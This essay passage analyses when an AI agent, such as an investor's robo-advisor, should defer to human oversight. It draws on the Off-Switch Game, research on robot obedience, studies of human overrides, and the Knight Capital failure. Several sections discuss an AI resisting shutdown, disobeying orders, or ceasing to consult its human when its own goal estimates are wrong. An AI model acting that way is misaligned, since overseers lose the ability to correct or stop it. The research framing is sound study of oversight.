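*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this choice. The paper is about future AI systems that might resist a shutdown, but the logic also applies to an investor's agent. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. Switching off is worth zero.

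If the human always judges correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting on its own. It does better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad, because the human allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. This holds even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good. But the human has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

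A simplified version shows how competent the human has to be. Let G be the expected gain from the system's good proposals, L the expected loss from its bad ones, and p the chance that the human misjudges a proposal. Then

acting alone yields G − L

asking first yields (1 − p)G − pL

Asking is better when p is below L/(G + L). Suppose 80% of the proposals from Ruth's agent would gain $10 and 20% would lose $20. Then G is $8 and L is $4, so asking is better if Ruth is wrong less than a third of the time. The second row of the table is for a better agent, with 95% good proposals.

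| Agent's proposals | Acts alone | Asks, Ruth wrong 10% of the time | Asks, Ruth wrong 40% of the time | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good, 20% bad | $4.00 | $6.80 | $3.20 | 33% |
| 95% good, 5% bad | $8.50 | $8.45 | $5.30 | 9.5% |

A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten helps the first agent a lot but slightly hinders the second. Asking also takes time. If each question takes $1 worth of Ruth's attention, the limit for the first agent drops to 25%, and even a perfect reviewer would only break even with the second.

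A single error rate hides the difference between rejecting good proposals and approving bad ones. If a is the chance that Ruth rejects a good proposal and b the chance that she approves a bad one, asking pays when

aG < (1 − b)L

If a person approves everything, the result is the same as if the agent had acted alone. Faced with a stream of approval requests, the coding testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. If Ruth let through the same share of the first agent's bad proposals, asking her would be worthwhile only if she rejected fewer than 7% of the good ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points out that asking more often can make over-approval worse.

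*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the original game for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and proved that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

### When mistakes cluster, or the goal is wrong

In part of their analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human make mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth U is

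1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. With a β of 10, she would wrongly reject 27% of proposals that gain $10 but approve only 12% of those that lose $20. A frightened investor is closer to the opposite, since she makes her worst mistakes when the most money is at stake.

Suppose Ruth misjudges 10% of the first agent's proposals in ordinary months and 50% after market falls, and that a tenth of the proposals come after falls. The best policy is to ask her in ordinary months and let the agent act alone after falls, when asking yields $2 per proposal and acting alone yields $4. Judging only by her average error rate of 14%, which is well under the limit of a third, would lead to asking her every time. The best policy earns only 20 cents more per proposal on average than always asking, but $2 more if the trades after a fall are ten times as large.

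This assumes that the agent stays reliable in a crash. If half of its proposals were bad after a fall, acting alone would lose $5 per proposal and asking a panicky Ruth would lose $2.50. Pausing would lose nothing, so it would be the best policy until the agent or Ruth could judge properly.

If the agent has the wrong goal, its estimates of G and L are wrong too. Suppose 95% of its proposals are good by the goal it was given, but only 60% are good by what Ruth actually wants. The agent would calculate that it should stop consulting anyone who errs more than 9.5% of the time. Yet acting alone loses her $2 per proposal, while asking her would gain $3.20 even if she errs 20% of the time. An agent or provider that uses its own estimates to decide when to stop asking will therefore stop too early in the cases where the human matters most.

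Keeping the power to override the agent helps Ruth only if she can see that the goal is wrong. It protects her if the agent misread her instructions or her circumstances have changed. But if she asked for too little risk because she was afraid, the same fear will lead her to approve proposals that are too cautious.

### Whether to obey

Asking a person first assumes that the system then does what the person says. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, questioned that assumption with a model in which a human gives a robot an order in every round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The human knows her own values but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer her values from all her orders so far.

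An obedient robot can do no better than the orders it receives, but one that learns from many orders can average out the human's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it should sometimes disobey a human who makes mistakes. In their simulations, the robot eventually gained more from disobeying when the human made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn what she wanted because her orders were less informative.

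These results depend on the robot's model including the kinds of things the human cares about. When the model left some out, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, a robo-advisor whose model doesn't account for house purchases may mistake a sensible withdrawal for panic. Including irrelevant factors did much less harm.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking its model of the human's values. After each order, it works out which action it would have chosen if that order were its only evidence about those values. That action should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, a robot that made this check did better than one that didn't when its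 model was incomplete, and just as well when its model was complete.

The argument for disobedience is weaker for investors like Ruth than for the human in the model, whose mistakes are random, because Ruth's may not be. If Ruth sells whenever prices fall, her errors don't average out. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err as their model assumes, and they recommend that systems lean toward obedience for now.

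### People who knew no more than the system

In theory, a person improves on a good system mainly by having information the system lacks. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues studied a case in which the human had no such advantage. In September 2021, they worked with a large German savings bank and asked 27 bankers to assess personal loans as investments. The bankers saw the same seven facts about each loan as a conventional machine learning model (not a language model) that predicted defaults with 73% accuracy.

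Each banker assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk rating and then gave a final recommendation. The final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The bankers did make the advice more persuasive. That autumn, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, first alone and then with advice. Those who learned that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice 15.5 points more often than those who got advice from the AI alone. Customers who believed the advice came from a banker without AI followed it about as closely. Yang and colleagues conclude that a human's involvement makes people more comfortable with the advice, rather than convincing them it is better.

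Customers gained from trusting the advice because it was right for seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been bad, the same trust would have cost them money. It can therefore be worth paying a person to have the final say even if she never improves a decision, provided the system is good and the client would otherwise ignore its advice.

### Judges who overruled an algorithm

Some people know more than the system, but many who override it don't. The best evidence comes from bail decisions in a large US city, where judges see an algorithm's prediction of whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the judges' decisions with the algorithm's. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial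 Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Comparing judges with an algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between the judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate.

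The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The other one in ten did better than the algorithm.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference lay in what else they considered. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, none of which was available to the algorithm. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted to bad news. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in accuracy. Such overreactions cluster after a loss, so asking a person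 to decide at that point does more harm.

The best judges would be hard to spot in advance. They had much the same experience, politics and demographics as the others, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues could identify them only because each had decided many cases. A private investor who lives through one crash every ten years will never build a record like that.

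### Overrides that a company could sort

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so the merchant's knowledge counts for more.

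Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested whether a company can tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default and category managers can replace them with lower ones. Managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they set the same discount in every country. The researchers ranked the managers' proposed prices by their expected profit margin relative to that of the algorithm's price.

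In the first experiment, they secretly blocked a random selection of the proposals in the worse half of the ranking for 15 days. Profit on those products was 237% higher than it would have been without the blocking, partly because some of them would have lost money. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked proposals regardless of ranking. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38%, and profit didn't change significantly. Blocking the better half of the proposals reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to raise it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

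Neither a ban on overrides nor complete freedom was best. However, two weeks is a short time to judge price cuts, since some managers discount products to clear stock that will be hard to sell later. The managers may therefore have done better than the experiments suggest.

People can also notice when a system malfunctions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool that helped staff decide which calls to a child maltreatment hotline to investigate. A glitch made the tool show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information about the call that didn't depend on the tool. An investor who knows what her agent does only from its own reports has no independent information to check them against.

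### Stopping too late

The power to stop a system is of little use if the system works faster than its owner can react. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a software error. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator, a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that no longer tracked when an order was complete, so when 212 customer orders reached that server, it kept sending new ones to the market. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had bought $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of stocks it didn't own.

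Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building up, but the monitoring software sent no automatic warnings, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. The positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so they would have passed that limit in about a second.

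One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped some of its strategies when they exceeded their loss limits, but the firm had no such shutdown on the system that failed. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to SEC (2013).

Knight's router was ordinary software following a faulty rule, but AI agents raise the same difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches may not work for agents that act at superhuman speed, and that some actions cannot be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person only after such an action as notification, not control.

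### Four remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Error it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an override takes effect | Fear or excitement that fades | Sound overrides also have to wait |
| Stopping rule written in advance | Failures faster than anyone can react | False alarms |
| Overrides only for people with extra information | Second-guessing a system that knows as much | Someone has to judge the information |
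| Asking people which decisions to keep | Loss of control that people don't want | People may keep what they do badly |

A two-week wait before an override takes effect might have prevented some of the sales that small investors as a group made in early April 2025 and soon reversed. Whether a delay saves money overall depends on how many overrides are mistakes. Suppose half of the mistaken overrides are dropped during the wait, saving $1,000 each, while the wait costs $500 for each sound one. If 60 out of 100 overrides are mistakes, the delay saves $30,000 and costs $20,000. If only 40 are mistakes, it saves $20,000 and costs $30,000. These figures are only an illustration, because none of the robo-advisor experiments described so far tested such a delay.

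A delay would have been disastrous at Knight, where each minute cost about $10 million, so pausing and selling should have separate rules. Ruth should be able to freeze her agent at once, which leaves her holdings as they are. An instruction to sell everything or raise her risk level could take effect after a wait, unless she needs the cash. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes a similar case for interventions that let a system resume afterwards, instead of only an emergency stop.

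**Stopping rules.** A stopping rule based on the system's own behavior is safer than one based on the market. At Knight, a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault. A rule such as "sell if the fund drops 10%", by contrast, is a trading decision. Even good rules raise false alarms at bad times. If stocks fell by 30%, Ruth's robo-advisor would have to buy about $6,100 of them to bring them back to 60% of her portfolio, and a rule that halted unusually large trades would block the purchase. The brokerage traders who moved their loss limits show that a rule gives little protection if its owner can relax it at will. Loosening a limit could therefore require a wait, while tightening it could take effect at once.

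Before accepting an override, a robo-advisor could ask the client what she knows that isn't in its data. "I'm losing my job in March" is a good answer, but "the market looks terrible" isn't, because the system already has market data. The main weakness is that someone or something has to judge the answer. Zalando's filter relied on the algorithm's own forecasts, so it would have failed if those forecasts were badly wrong, which is when overrides matter most. A firm can also block its employees' decisions more easily than it can refuse a client who wants her own money back, so a robo-advisor should ask the question and record the answer, but leave the decision to her.

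Ruth could instead decide in advance which kinds of decision to hand over. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice for a person and a machine that each see different facts. It shows that an agent that is sometimes far off can be more useful than one built to do equally well in every case. Suppose Ruth's ideal share of stocks moves 8 points up or down with market conditions, which only the agent sees, and is 20 points lower when her job is at risk, which only she knows. Her job is at risk half the time. An agent built to do equally well in both cases would aim for the middle and always miss by 10 points. Ruth misses by 8 on her own, so she would never use it. An agent that assumes her job is safe would be exactly right half the time and 20 points off otherwise. She would use it when her job was safe and decide for herself when it wasn't.

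Greenwood and colleagues measure loss as the square of the error. Working alone, the second agent has an average loss of 200, compared with 100 for the first. But with the second agent available, Ruth's average loss falls from 64 to 32. A system that does worse by itself can therefore be the better one to delegate to, if the person knows when not to use it.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults, conducted between April and July 2026, about tasks in nine areas of life. For personal finance, 17% of answers favored letting AI do the entire task and 19% favored letting it do none. People trusted a human and an AI working together more than an AI alone, and many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes."

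Letting people keep the decisions they want to keep respects their wishes, but wanting to make a decision doesn't mean being good at it. In the Italian trading experiment, the people with the strongest disposition effect were somewhat less likely than others to adopt an algorithm. The survey was also hypothetical, and 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI.

People may also want to delegate more as they use these systems. Respondents who trusted the AI more, or had already used AI for the task, wanted to hand over more of it. Relaxing oversight somewhat is reasonable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends matching oversight to an action's risk and reversibility and relaxing it as an agent proves reliable. But a clean record is limited evidence of reliability. An agent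 that has made 100 trades without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, even if future trades resemble past ones. If all 100 took place in a calm year, they are very weak evidence of what the agent would do in a crash.
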